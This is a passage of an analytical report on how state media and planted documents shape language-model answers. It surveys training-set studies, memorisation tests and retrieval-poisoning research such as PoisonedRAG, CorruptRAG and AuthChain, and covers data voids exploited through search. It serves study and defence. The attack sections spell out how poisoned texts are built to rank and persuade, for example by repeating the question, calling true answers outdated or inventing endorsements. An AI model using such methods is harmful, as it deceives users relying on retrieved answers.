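A developer may discard much of what a crawler stores, so the next place to look is a finished training set. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a family of open training sets made from Common Crawl, for pages from state media websites. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages. State media here includes independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets under editorial control, such as the Russian state broadcaster RT. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

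While the controlled share rose, state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages. Multiplying the figures gives the controlled outlets about 0.14% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025, so their presence hardly grew. The biggest change after 2024 was that independent outlets blocked crawlers, and their page counts fell several-fold. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year. With 2022 labels, the controlled share rises slightly less, from 33% to 82%.

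State media make up a much larger share of the data in languages with little text online. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, compared with only 0.2% of the Chinese ones. In both Uyghur and Belarusian, somewhat over half of the state media pages come from controlled outlets. State media also supply 6.4% of the Scottish Gaelic pages, but all of those come from independent broadcasters.

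The low Chinese figure is misleading because counting by website misses text that other sites have copied. Waight and colleagues searched for the text itself. They combined about 531,000 newspaper articles that a previous study had traced to central government scripts with about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They compared this material, which they call state-coordinated media, with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, another open training set derived from Common Crawl.

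The comparison scored each pair of documents from 0 to 1 based on shared sequences of five words, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that cutoff. One judged that 86% of the pairs showed copying from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did. By this measure, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

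Only about 12% of the 3.1 million matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten domains with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matches were partial, often on pages that combined several unrelated items, and standard official phrases probably account for many of them. The total therefore overstates the number of reprinted government articles.

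The study's companion materials repeat that state-coordinated text is 41 times as common in CulturaX as Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio compares state text found anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own domain. When Waight and colleagues searched for copied Wikipedia text the same way they had searched for state text, the ratio fell to about 12.

Even a match in CulturaX or FineWeb doesn't show that a particular model learned from it. The Latvian company Tilde used both datasets for TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages, but first removed websites on blacklists of propaganda outlets (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). Tilde still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the rest, so it used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of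 the Russian documents, presumably including independent Russian reporting on the war, since the filter selected documents by subject rather than accuracy.

### What models can recite

Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had been trained on state-coordinated text. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of that text and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They then gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending, allowing small differences. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, rates at least as high as those for the other phrases.

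Repetition across the Chinese web probably explains the result, and a model could have learned an official slogan from any of the sites that repeat it. The researchers ruled out predictability by counting the different ways each opening continued in a sample of CulturaX, where the state phrases had more possible endings than the ordinary ones. The models could also reproduce some three-sentence passages from widely reprinted articles, which is better evidence that the articles themselves were in the training data.

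The team later repeated the phrase test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer and larger models completed more of the phrases (see the companion page *Memorization Evidence*), but some of that increase may come from changes in the method. The newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and the scoring now accepted a match anywhere in the reply, so longer replies had more chances to match. The team also instructed these models to continue the text without comment. Comparing state phrases with ordinary ones within a single model is more reliable, because both were tested the same way, and the models again completed the state phrases more often.

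DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base to study Russian and Chinese propaganda in English. This large open model from Meta has not been trained to be a chatbot. The researchers entered the opening of a known article and let the model continue.

| Content | In Common Crawl | Llama's continuation |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on alleged US "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
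| Site of Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No match |
| Glassbridge news pages | Stored without article text | No match |
| Chinese state TV press release on a Glassbridge site | Stored with its text | Almost word for word |
| Pravda network's English site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Too recent to test |

The RT article must have reached Llama's training data in some form, though not necessarily from RT's own site. The same applies to the press release, since press releases usually appear on many sites. The failure with Doppelgänger is harder to interpret. DFRLab takes it to show that presence in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee inclusion in training, which is true, and Meta may well have filtered the site out. But models can reproduce only a small part of their training data. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of 1% for GPT-J, a model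 with 6 billion weights. Llama could have been trained on all of the Doppelgänger pages and still failed the test, especially if each page appeared only once or twice.

The test can't show anything about the Pravda network, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, when most of the network's articles did not yet exist. As late as November 2024, Common Crawl held only 37 of the network's English pages. Llama can't have trained on a Pravda article from 2025, so it would be expected to fail to continue one, and if it repeated a claim from the article, it would have learned the claim elsewhere, perhaps from RT. Reports of chatbots repeating Pravda claims don't establish that the models were trained on the network's articles either, because a chatbot can find the pages by searching.

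A better test would use a model trained on crawls from 2025, with search turned off, and passages that appear only on Pravda sites. DFRLab considers chatbots unsuitable for text completion because their later training hides what the underlying model would write. But in their follow-up, Waight and colleagues used a simple instruction to get several chatbots to continue text. If such a chatbot reproduced the rest of a Pravda passage, that would be evidence that the passage was in its training data, but a failure to do so would not be evidence that it was absent.

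### Whether answers change

The only experiment in *Nature* that changes the training text and then measures the answers uses Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. Waight and colleagues trained separate copies of it on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one of three kinds:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, with similar topics, years and lengths;
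- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, without the ones that overlapped with state-coordinated media.

Every copy then received the same training, mostly in English, to answer questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 Chinese-language questions about China with those of a copy trained on none of the extra Chinese documents. If the added text made no difference, each copy would give the more favourable answer about half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, a copy gave it almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

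One question was whether China is an autocracy. The unchanged model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages both answered that it is. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is not and called China a democratic country. The copy trained on the other newspaper articles also answered no, but described the political system as a hybrid.

This experiment exaggerates what would happen in normal training. The scripted articles came near the end, when new text tends to have more influence, and they were the only Chinese text the copy received, whereas 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX match such text. The researchers also used LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They found the same pattern with the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The effect weakened when they translated the question-answering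 examples into Chinese, so a company that does a lot of its later training in Chinese might remove some of the effect.

The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese and spread mainly to languages with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. To test this, Waight and colleagues put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, which is no different from chance.

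With a language model as the judge and a different set of questions, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Each company's larger model had the larger gap. The pattern was the same for questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, so the result doesn't depend on the researchers' wording.

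The last study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Across 4,941 prompts and four models, answers in the national language were more favourable to the government, relative to answers in English, in countries with a less free press. A later check with newer models, on the companion page *Cross-National Audit*, has the same overall result. Unlike the original study, it leaves out questions that a model refused to answer. This hardly affects the result for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so its result covers only about two-thirds of them.

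### Other reasons for the gap

Answers about a country could be more favourable in its national language even without state media or other government involvement. People may write more warmly about their own country, some languages may have more polite conventions, and AI companies may train their chatbots more carefully in English than in Turkmen.

The audits make some of these explanations less likely. Waight and colleagues found no clear preference for Britain and the United States in Chinese answers, which we would expect if Chinese were just a more polite language. Comparisons with Spanish gave similar results across the 37 countries, so the gap does not depend on unusually critical English text. In the countries with the freest press, the models showed no gap or a slight one in the opposite direction, whereas ordinary patriotism should make Danish answers about Denmark, for example,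 warmer than English ones.

However, the countries with the freest press in the study are all in northern Europe, and they also differ from Turkmenistan and Vietnam in wealth, public opinion and how much text their citizens put online. A correlation across 37 countries can't separate the effects of these factors from the effect of press freedom.

The pretraining experiment addresses the objection more directly, because every copy had the same later training and only the Chinese text varied. Scripted articles had a larger effect than other newspaper articles on broadly similar topics, so the language alone can't be responsible. But ordinary web pages also made the model more favourable. When the copy trained on those pages was asked whether local elections in China are fair, its answer was that they are and that the country has a multi-party system. At least some of the gap would probably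 exist even if no model had ever been trained on a scripted article.

It is hard to decide whether that remaining part counts as state influence, because the ordinary pages come from a web that the Chinese government censors. They may favour the government because their writers like it or because censors removed critical pages. Separating these explanations would require uncensored Chinese text on the same subjects, which the experiment didn't include.

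State-written text can therefore produce the kind of gap seen in commercial models, and it probably causes part of that gap. Nobody outside the companies can say how much. To find out, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the state text, which would be very expensive for a large model. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their six studies is decisive alone and base their case on all of them together. That seems reasonable for the claim that state media have some influence, but the 75.3% figure doesn't measure how much.

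### Poison without a poisoner

The scripted articles date from 2012 to 2022 and were written for readers of Chinese newspapers. Waight and colleagues compare the process to training-data poisoning, "although it does not necessarily require intent". In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026), they add that they have no evidence that governments were trying to influence models. These articles don't qualify as poisoning if the term means placing content to make a model behave as an attacker wants.

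Under a definition of poisoning based on intent, the Pravda network's pages count as poison if DFRLab is right about the network's purpose, although no one has shown that a model learned anything from them. The same definition would probably exclude an RT article from January 2023 that Llama could recite, because the article appears to have been written for human readers.

Falsehood doesn't work well as a criterion either. State outlets publish accurate football results, and whether China is a democracy depends partly on how one defines the word. Governments also publish vaccination schedules. Waight and colleagues examined 41 of these, from more than 59 countries, and concluded that official health information can influence models' answers too. Most people would presumably want a chatbot to learn a country's correct schedule, and it learns the schedule in much the same way as it learns a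 slogan.

The author's purpose makes no difference to how training text changes w, the chance of a false answer from the weights. Bergmanis and colleagues didn't have to establish that purpose before they filtered their Russian data. But knowing it helps predict what happens after a developer installs such a filter. An operation that targets language models has a reason to move to new domains and rewrite its pages until they pass, while a ministry that writes for newspaper readers has no such reason.

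## How a planted document is retrieved and believed

An article that a ministry scripts today can affect a model's weights only after a crawl, several filters and a training run, but a false document in a collection that a chatbot searches can change its next answer. For this to happen, the document must rank in the top-k for the user's question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. Retrieval corresponds to r in the formula for a false answer, and belief corresponds to a.

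Researchers have shown that an attacker who can add text to a collection can usually get that text retrieved and reflected in the model's answer. Their experiments provide much less evidence about how often an attacker can add the text, or how well it would rank on the open web.

### Rank matters more than size

Suppose someone asks what year the Calder Street tram depot closed, and the collection holds four documents. The retriever scores each one for similarity to the question and passes the two with the highest scores to the model, so k = 2. The scores in this example are invented.

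| Document | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| Page about the depot's closure, with the right year | 0.82 |
| Planted page, with a false year | 0.78 |
| History of the tram line | 0.61 |
| Recipe for lentil soup | 0.05 |

The model receives the honest page and the planted one. If the owner adds ten million documents about other subjects, all scoring below 0.61, the top two don't change and the model still receives the same pages. If the owner instead adds one more honest page about the closure, with a score of 0.80, the planted page drops to third place and has no effect.

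In general, a planted text P reaches the model for question Q if

S(Q, P) > t

where S is the similarity score and t is the kth highest score among all the other documents. In the example, t was 0.61 at first, and the second honest page raised it to 0.80. The size of the collection matters only through t. A larger collection is more likely to hold several good pages on a given subject, but on an obscure subject it may hold no more than a small one. In training, every true statement about a fact competes with the false ones. Here a planted page competes only with the documents near the top of one ranking.

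Retrieving more pages (a larger k) makes the planted page more likely to reach the model, but it also adds genuine pages. With k = 3, the planted page would be retrieved again, along with two genuine ones.

### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) built an attack around these two conditions. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds a few short texts to the collection. They can't read the documents already there, and they can't inspect or query the language model. They also have no access to the retriever in the black-box setting, but they have its weights in the white-box setting, which is realistic when a system uses a public retriever, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default.

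Each planted text has two parts, one for each condition. For the belief condition, the attacker asks a language model to write about 30 words that support the false answer. They give a model this passage alone, ask the question, and generate a new passage if the model doesn't give the false answer. GPT-4 needed only 1.2 to 2.7 attempts on average, depending on the dataset. For the retrieval condition, the black-box attacker puts the question itself in front of the passage, because no other text is more similar to the question. The white-box attacker starts from the question and uses a program to swap words and raise the similarity score further.

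Zou and colleagues also tested each part alone, planting five texts per question in a collection made for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. When the texts contained only the question, the retriever returned all of them, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of questions. When the texts contained only the false passage, 48% of them reached the top five, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 69% of questions. With both parts, 96% of the texts reached the top five, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of questions.

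The extra part was unnecessary on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The false passages alone reached the top five 99% of the time and succeeded on every question. This may be because such questions name several people or places, which a passage about the answer repeats anyway. An ordinary false paragraph can therefore be retrieved without any trick aimed at the retriever.

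The main experiments used 100 questions from each of three datasets, with five planted texts per question and k = 5. Two of the datasets draw their text from Wikipedia and the third, MS-MARCO, from web pages. Eight models answered the questions: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and five open models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families.

| Collection | Clean texts | Planted share of the top five, black-box | Success across models, black-box | Success across models, white-box |
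|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 96% | 88–97% | 94–99% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 100% | 93–99% | 91–99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 89% | 89–96% | 74–93% |

An attack counted as successful if the model's reply contained the chosen wrong answer. This test could count replies that mention the wrong answer only to reject it, so Zou and colleagues also checked five models' Natural Questions replies by hand. In the black-box setting, the manual and automatic success rates differed by at most five percentage points. The models' ordinary errors explain little of the success, because planted texts containing only the question produced the chosen answer 2% to 6% of the time across the three datasets.

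Giving the attacker the retriever's weights made little difference, since the black-box texts already ranked high. The size of the collection also made little difference. When Zou and colleagues planted texts for the same questions in a copy of Wikipedia with 21 million passages, black-box success with PaLM 2 was 94% to 100%, compared with 91% to 99% in the original collections.

### When all five texts are false

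The attack succeeded about 90% of the time under conditions that made correct answers unlikely. The attacker planted five texts and the retriever returned five, so in most cases the model saw only planted text. Zou and colleagues' example prompt also tells the model to answer from the context. The experiment shows that five planted texts can fill the top five results in a collection of millions, but it is a weak test of how a model chooses between true and false documents.

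When the retriever returned more texts, the model received more genuine ones alongside the planted ones. With 50 texts retrieved (k = 50) and still only five planted, black-box success on HotpotQA fell to 41%. Zou and colleagues count this as a failed defence, which is reasonable, since only a tenth of the texts were false. But 41% is less than half the headline rate, though the attacker could recover some of the loss by planting more texts.

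Two more elaborate systems, Self-RAG and CRAG, check how useful the retrieved texts are before the model relies on them, but the attack still succeeded on 70% to 87% of questions. Checking relevance doesn't help much because a planted text is highly relevant to its question, even though it is false.

Five texts are also more than an attacker would usually need for a majority. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had GPT-4o-mini judge the top five clean texts for 50 of the Natural Questions queries. For most queries, fewer than three of the five were relevant. An attacker who can plant only one text has a harder task, because that text is usually retrieved with at least one relevant clean text.

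### Attacks with one document

Zhang and colleagues first limited PoisonedRAG to one text per question. Its black-box success rate fell to between 52% and 83% on four OpenAI models, although the text was still among the top five results at least 97% of the time. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the belief condition, where later attacks made most of their gains.

The CorruptRAG attack plants a text that mentions the correct answer, calls it outdated, and presents the false answer as the latest finding. An accurate document in the same context then looks like an example of the outdated information. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the chatbot. CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. Success stayed at a similar level when the retriever returned 30 texts instead of 5, so adding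 accurate documents to the context did little to weaken the attack.

AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025), writes a document that covers every person, place and relation named in the question, and adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution. Chang and colleagues tested it on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and DeepSeek-V3-0324. They report how often each document reached the top five and how often the attack succeeded, so r and a can be estimated separately. If an attack can succeed only when the model has read the planted document, a is the success rate divided by r.

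| Dataset | Attack, one document each | r | Average success | Implied a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 100% | 59.5% | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA | AuthChain | 98% | 87.0% | 0.89 |
| MS-MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 93% | 44.8% | 0.48 |
| MS-MARCO | AuthChain | 91% | 81.5% | 0.90 |
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 97% | 56.2% | 0.58 |
| Natural Questions | AuthChain | 94% | 77.8% | 0.83 |

AuthChain documents ranked slightly worse than PoisonedRAG's, but the models adopted their claims much more often. The invented endorsement and date account for part of this. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory and put false documents next to correct ones. When three-quarters of the documents were correct, GPT-4o gave the false answer on only 2.5% of questions if the false documents just swapped in the wrong answer. That rose to 46.1% if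 they also claimed the backing of an authority.

Three rounds of dialogue on the subject before the question reduced AuthChain's success rate against GPT-3.5 from 74–90% to 54–61%. Chang and colleagues suspect this is because the dialogue contained support for the correct answer. Most tests of these attacks use a single question with no earlier conversation, so they may somewhat overstate the success rate for a user who has already discussed the topic.

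The most recent of these attacks is ToxicRAG, from September 2026. Its example about *Sense and Sensibility* is a story in which newly discovered contracts corrected the record. Lu and colleagues tested such stories on four small models, with 4 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. With one planted document per question, the attack succeeded 86% to 91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO.

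Their results also show that a planted document needn't rank first. On Natural Questions, a planted document held first place for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and for only 47% under ToxicRAG, yet PoisonedRAG succeeded on at most 46% of questions. There can be a trade-off between the two conditions. On MS-MARCO, at least one planted document reached the top five for 88% of questions under PoisonedRAG and 66% under ToxicRAG, but PoisonedRAG's success was still lower, at 34% to 43%. Repeating the question helps a text rank, while a coherent story helps it persuade. (Lu and colleagues counted any planted document, including ones written for other questions, so the retrieval figures are upper limits.)

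These tests used very small collections, however. The main run on Natural Questions indexed 115 to 127 clean passages and 100 planted ones, so almost half of the collection was false. HotpotQA had 200 clean passages, and MS-MARCO had 9,139.

By the argument about t, a small collection isn't a problem in itself, and Lu and colleagues kept the passages that the datasets mark as relevant. But with only a little over one clean passage per question, most of the top five must be documents about something else. The planted document then has almost no competition, so the experiment barely tests the retrieval condition. MS-MARCO had many more clean passages per question, and there the retriever missed the planted documents for at least a third of the questions. In a further test on HotpotQA with up to 100,000 clean documents, ToxicRAG's success varied less than that of CorruptRAG's simpler version,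 though each data point came from a single run.

Success rates depend heavily on who ran the test. With one text, GPT-4o and MS-MARCO, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 61% of questions according to Zhang and colleagues and on 25% according to Chang and colleagues. CorruptRAG's success rate was 84% to 98% in its inventors' tests and 28% to 77% in those of Lu and colleagues, who used smaller models, another retriever and a language model as judge. Each team's own attack did best in its own comparison. Xu and colleagues warn in their survey that readers can't rank attacks by success rates from papers with different targets and assumptions, and these results support that warning. It still seems safe to say that one well-written document is often enough for an attack to succeed in this kind of test, because three teams found this with three different attacks.

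None of the four papers tested a leading model from 2026. PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues, first released in 2024) tested especially old models. Newer models may be harder to mislead, but it would be unwise to assume so, because the attack partly exploits the system's instruction to rely on the retrieved text.

### What the experiments take for granted

In all four papers, the researchers added the planted documents to the index themselves. Zou and colleagues argue that a real attacker could edit Wikipedia, publish a website or work for the company that owns the collection, but they tried none of these. Chang and colleagues say that stores with strict access controls or content checks need further study, and Lu and colleagues state that their evaluation doesn't cover whether a given system would grant write access. The success rates therefore apply only if an attacker can get documents into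 the index, which might be trivial in one system and nearly impossible in another.

**The attacker knows the question** but doesn't need the user's exact words. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, the success rate of their black-box attack fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. AuthChain, which doesn't depend on copying the question, lost at most six points on any model.

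The attacker needs to know what fact the user will ask about. Zou and colleagues tried 1,000 questions that the attacker had not chosen. Only 0.3% of them retrieved a planted black-box text, and none of the answers changed. This narrow effect makes the attack hard to notice but limits its use. To shift answers across a whole subject, an attacker has to write separate texts for each question they can think of, or use a method built for unforeseen questions. Xu and colleagues classify 31 of 64 attack papers as covering a broader target than a fixed list of questions, although at least six of these are about extracting private documents instead of planting false ones. One of the others, GASLITE, uses information from inside the retriever to optimise text to rank for unseen questions about a concept.

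A model that writes its own search queries is harder to predict. Zou and colleagues tested an agent, a program in which the model repeatedly chooses a search, reads the results and decides what to do next. Black-box attacks succeeded 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three datasets, well below the rates for systems that searched once with the user's question. Zou and colleagues didn't separate the effects of the new queries and the extra searching, but both are normal in current chatbots.

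The retriever compares the question with the words of each document and gives no weight to who published it, so an anonymous passage can rank as high as an encyclopedia article. The model may have no better information about the source, since basic systems just join the retrieved texts together as context. If the only evidence of a text's reliability is in the text itself, the attacker can write that evidence too, which may help explain why an invented endorsement works so well.

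### Company files, Wikipedia and the open web

These assumptions fit some systems much better than others. The entries below are judgments, not measurements.

| Collection | Can an attacker add text? | Can they predict the question? | Does similarity alone decide the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company document store | Insiders can; outsiders only if the company indexes what they send | Often | Often |
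| Copy of Wikipedia | Yes, but editors may remove it before the copy is made | Often, for simple facts | Often, if the developer built the index |
| Open web | Yes | The topic, but not the chatbot's queries | No |

Once a planted text is inside, a company's document store is the setting most like the experiments. The company may well use a standard similarity search, perhaps with a public retriever, and the store may hold only one or two documents on a given matter, such as the approved supplier for a part. In that case the threshold t is low, and the model's weights probably contain nothing that would contradict a planted file. The main obstacle is getting the text into the store. An employee may be able to do this, and an outsider may have some access if the company automatically indexes incoming emails, support requests or suppliers' documents. But the high success rates in these experiments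 come from public trivia, and none of the experiments used a company's files, where the attack looks most plausible.

For Wikipedia, Zou and colleagues rely on the 6.5% that Carlini and colleagues estimated for well-timed edits, a share that real attackers would probably not reach. In their own Wikipedia test, Zou and colleagues added free-standing passages to the index instead of editing articles. In a real article, a false sentence would usually share its 100-word passage with honest text, which would change the similarity score, and an editor would probably notice a paragraph that opens with a user's question. But someone who edits an article can also delete the correct answer, which removes the strongest rival from the ranking. The attackers in these experiments could only add text, so a successful edit could do more damage than the tests suggest.

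Anyone can publish a page on the open web, but a chatbot receives it only if a search engine returns it, and web ranking depends on much more than similarity. In most of these experiments the retriever returned the planted text more than 90% of the time, but that figure doesn't apply to the web. The results on belief apply better, because a chatbot also reads fetched pages as part of its input, though that input may include more pages and identify the site each came from. Suppose the model adopts the claim with probability a = 0.85 whenever it reads the page. The attack then succeeds 81% of the time if the retrieval probability r is 0.95, as in a closed collection, but only about 4% of the time if r is 0.05.

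## What chatbots inherit from search engines

On the open web, a search engine's ranking largely determines r, the chance that a chatbot fetches a planted page. Website owners have long tried to influence these rankings, and the practice of shaping pages so that they rank higher, search engine optimisation (SEO), ranges from tidy page titles to outright deception. A chatbot that gets its pages from a search engine might therefore inherit the engine's weaknesses. The argument for this has three premises:

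1. The model reads only what the search engine returns.
2. People can game the ranking, and for rare queries there may be few reliable pages to rank.
3. The model doesn't make good what the ranking got wrong.

If all three premises are true, a false page at the top of the search results also reaches the chatbot's user, rewritten as an answer. The first premise is roughly right, and the second is clearly right for some queries. The third is doubtful because chatbots correct bad search results fairly often, though they seem to do so least where good pages are scarce.

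### How much depends on the search

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much chatbots depend on search when someone asks about recent news. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected articles from six BBC services: US & Canada, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Turkish and a French service for Africa. They used Gemini 3 Flash to write 25 multiple-choice questions a day for each service, about details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Six chatbots with search switched on then answered all 2,100 questions.

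Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o-mini 69.0%. The chatbots chose from five answer options, which makes the task easier than ordinary use. On a later day's questions, accuracy fell by about 16 points when they had to answer without the options.

Suzgun and colleagues also ran the US & Canada questions with search switched off. Accuracy fell by 31 percentage points for GPT-5 and 46 for Grok 4, with the other chatbots in between. Grok 4 went from 0.8 errors per 25 daily questions to 12.2. Without search, the chatbots still got 51% to 61% right, far above the 20% expected from guessing, probably because many of the questions concerned new developments in familiar stories.

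Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors from the main test by cause.

| Cause of the error | Share |
|---|---|
| The search found no relevant page, or too little | 38.8% |
| The search found a page on the same topic with different details | 32.7% |
| The answer was malformed and couldn't be scored | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the evidence with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
| The model misread a page or mixed up people, dates or qualifiers | 11.1% |

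The top two rows, which Suzgun and colleagues count as retrieval errors, add up to 71.5%. The exact share is uncertain, since all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. It also doesn't measure how many errors the search engine caused, because the model writes the queries and chooses among the results, and either step can go wrong even when the engine works well. The first premise should therefore say that the model reads what the engine returns for queries the model wrote. The unsupported claims that Amani and colleagues found in searched answers suggest that the model's weights also contribute to the answer.

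Publishers partly determine what a search engine can return. The BBC tells many AI crawlers not to collect its pages and has threatened legal action against companies that copy its articles. On questions that all came from BBC articles, Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. Claude still answered 90.4% of them correctly, so other outlets must have carried most of the facts. But blocking can favour state propaganda in search results, as it does in training data, because commercial publishers have a reason to block AI companies while propagandists have a reason to give them access.

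### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd, both of Microsoft, introduced the idea of a data void, a search query for which hardly any good information exists. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) quotes the description of these gaps as places where the available information "is limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". A search engine usually returns its best matches anyway. A planted page has to outrank thousands of others on a popular query, but in a void it may come first because it's the only match.

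Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells AI developers a product for blocking false claims. In her clearest example, from January 2025, Russian state media claimed that a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih had killed a Danish F-16 pilot named Jepp Hansen. Denmark's defence command denied having any such instructor. Until then, the name had been associated only with an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America, so a search for it would mostly find the false story. You.com and Meta's chatbot repeated the story as fact.

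By contrast, when NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, which journalists had covered in many languages, all but DeepSeek correctly described it as a Russian atrocity. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, though, because the models had probably also learned about Bucha in training.

**Invented subjects.** An attacker can create a void by inventing a subject that nobody has written about. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, posted an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. He told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked.

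According to Futurism's *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, repeated the article's claims too. Anthropic's Claude did not. Some of the answers mentioned that the article might be a joke, until Germain edited it to say it was not. A day is far too short for an article to pass through a crawl and a training run, so the chatbots must have found it by searching.

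This was one reporter's demonstration, without a count of how often each system repeated the claim. He also picked an easy target. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's data show practically no earlier searches on the subject, and there was no accurate ranking for the chatbots to find. A correct answer would have been that the contest probably never happened, even though the only page about it described it as real.

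Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival article that ranked herself first, but the chatbot went on naming Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other pages now repeated his claim, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. If he's right, the first person to fill a void has an advantage, and even a correction can add to the pages that mention the false claim. This is a single case, though, and Germain says there may have been other reasons.

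Companies use the same weakness to sell things. Germain mentions research in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind, and in about 44% of cases it cited a list in which a company had ranked itself first. An SEO consultant showed him that Google's AI results for hair transplant clinics in Turkey drew on press releases that someone had paid to distribute. Plenty of pages cover such subjects, but many were written by people with something to sell.

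Google changed its spam policy on 15 May 2026. The old version defined spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Google's systems into ranking content highly, and the new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" (Schwartz, *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*). The change extends existing rules rather than creating new ones, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Google can rank offending sites lower or remove them from its results.

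Read literally, the new wording covers the hot-dog article, since Germain wrote it to influence AI answers. But the article would have looked like any other blog post to a spam filter. Google's rules work best against methods that leave traces, such as hidden text or thousands of machine-written pages, and an attacker may not need those methods in a data void. The policy also applies only to Google's own search.

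A data void can also form when a reliable page disappears. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) describes how imitation shops appeared in ChatGPT's results after a retailer's official site disappeared.

In other cases the good page exists but the chatbot doesn't find it. Every chatbot that Suzgun and colleagues tested did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. The answers were online, because the questions came from published Hindi articles, but for these questions the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site. Some of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi carries more local news, which was harder in every language, and the researchers sent all queries from the United States, which may have favoured English results.

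Sadeghi cites tests by the *Times* of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite the Pravda network's pro-Kremlin sites when asked questions in less widely used languages (Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian).

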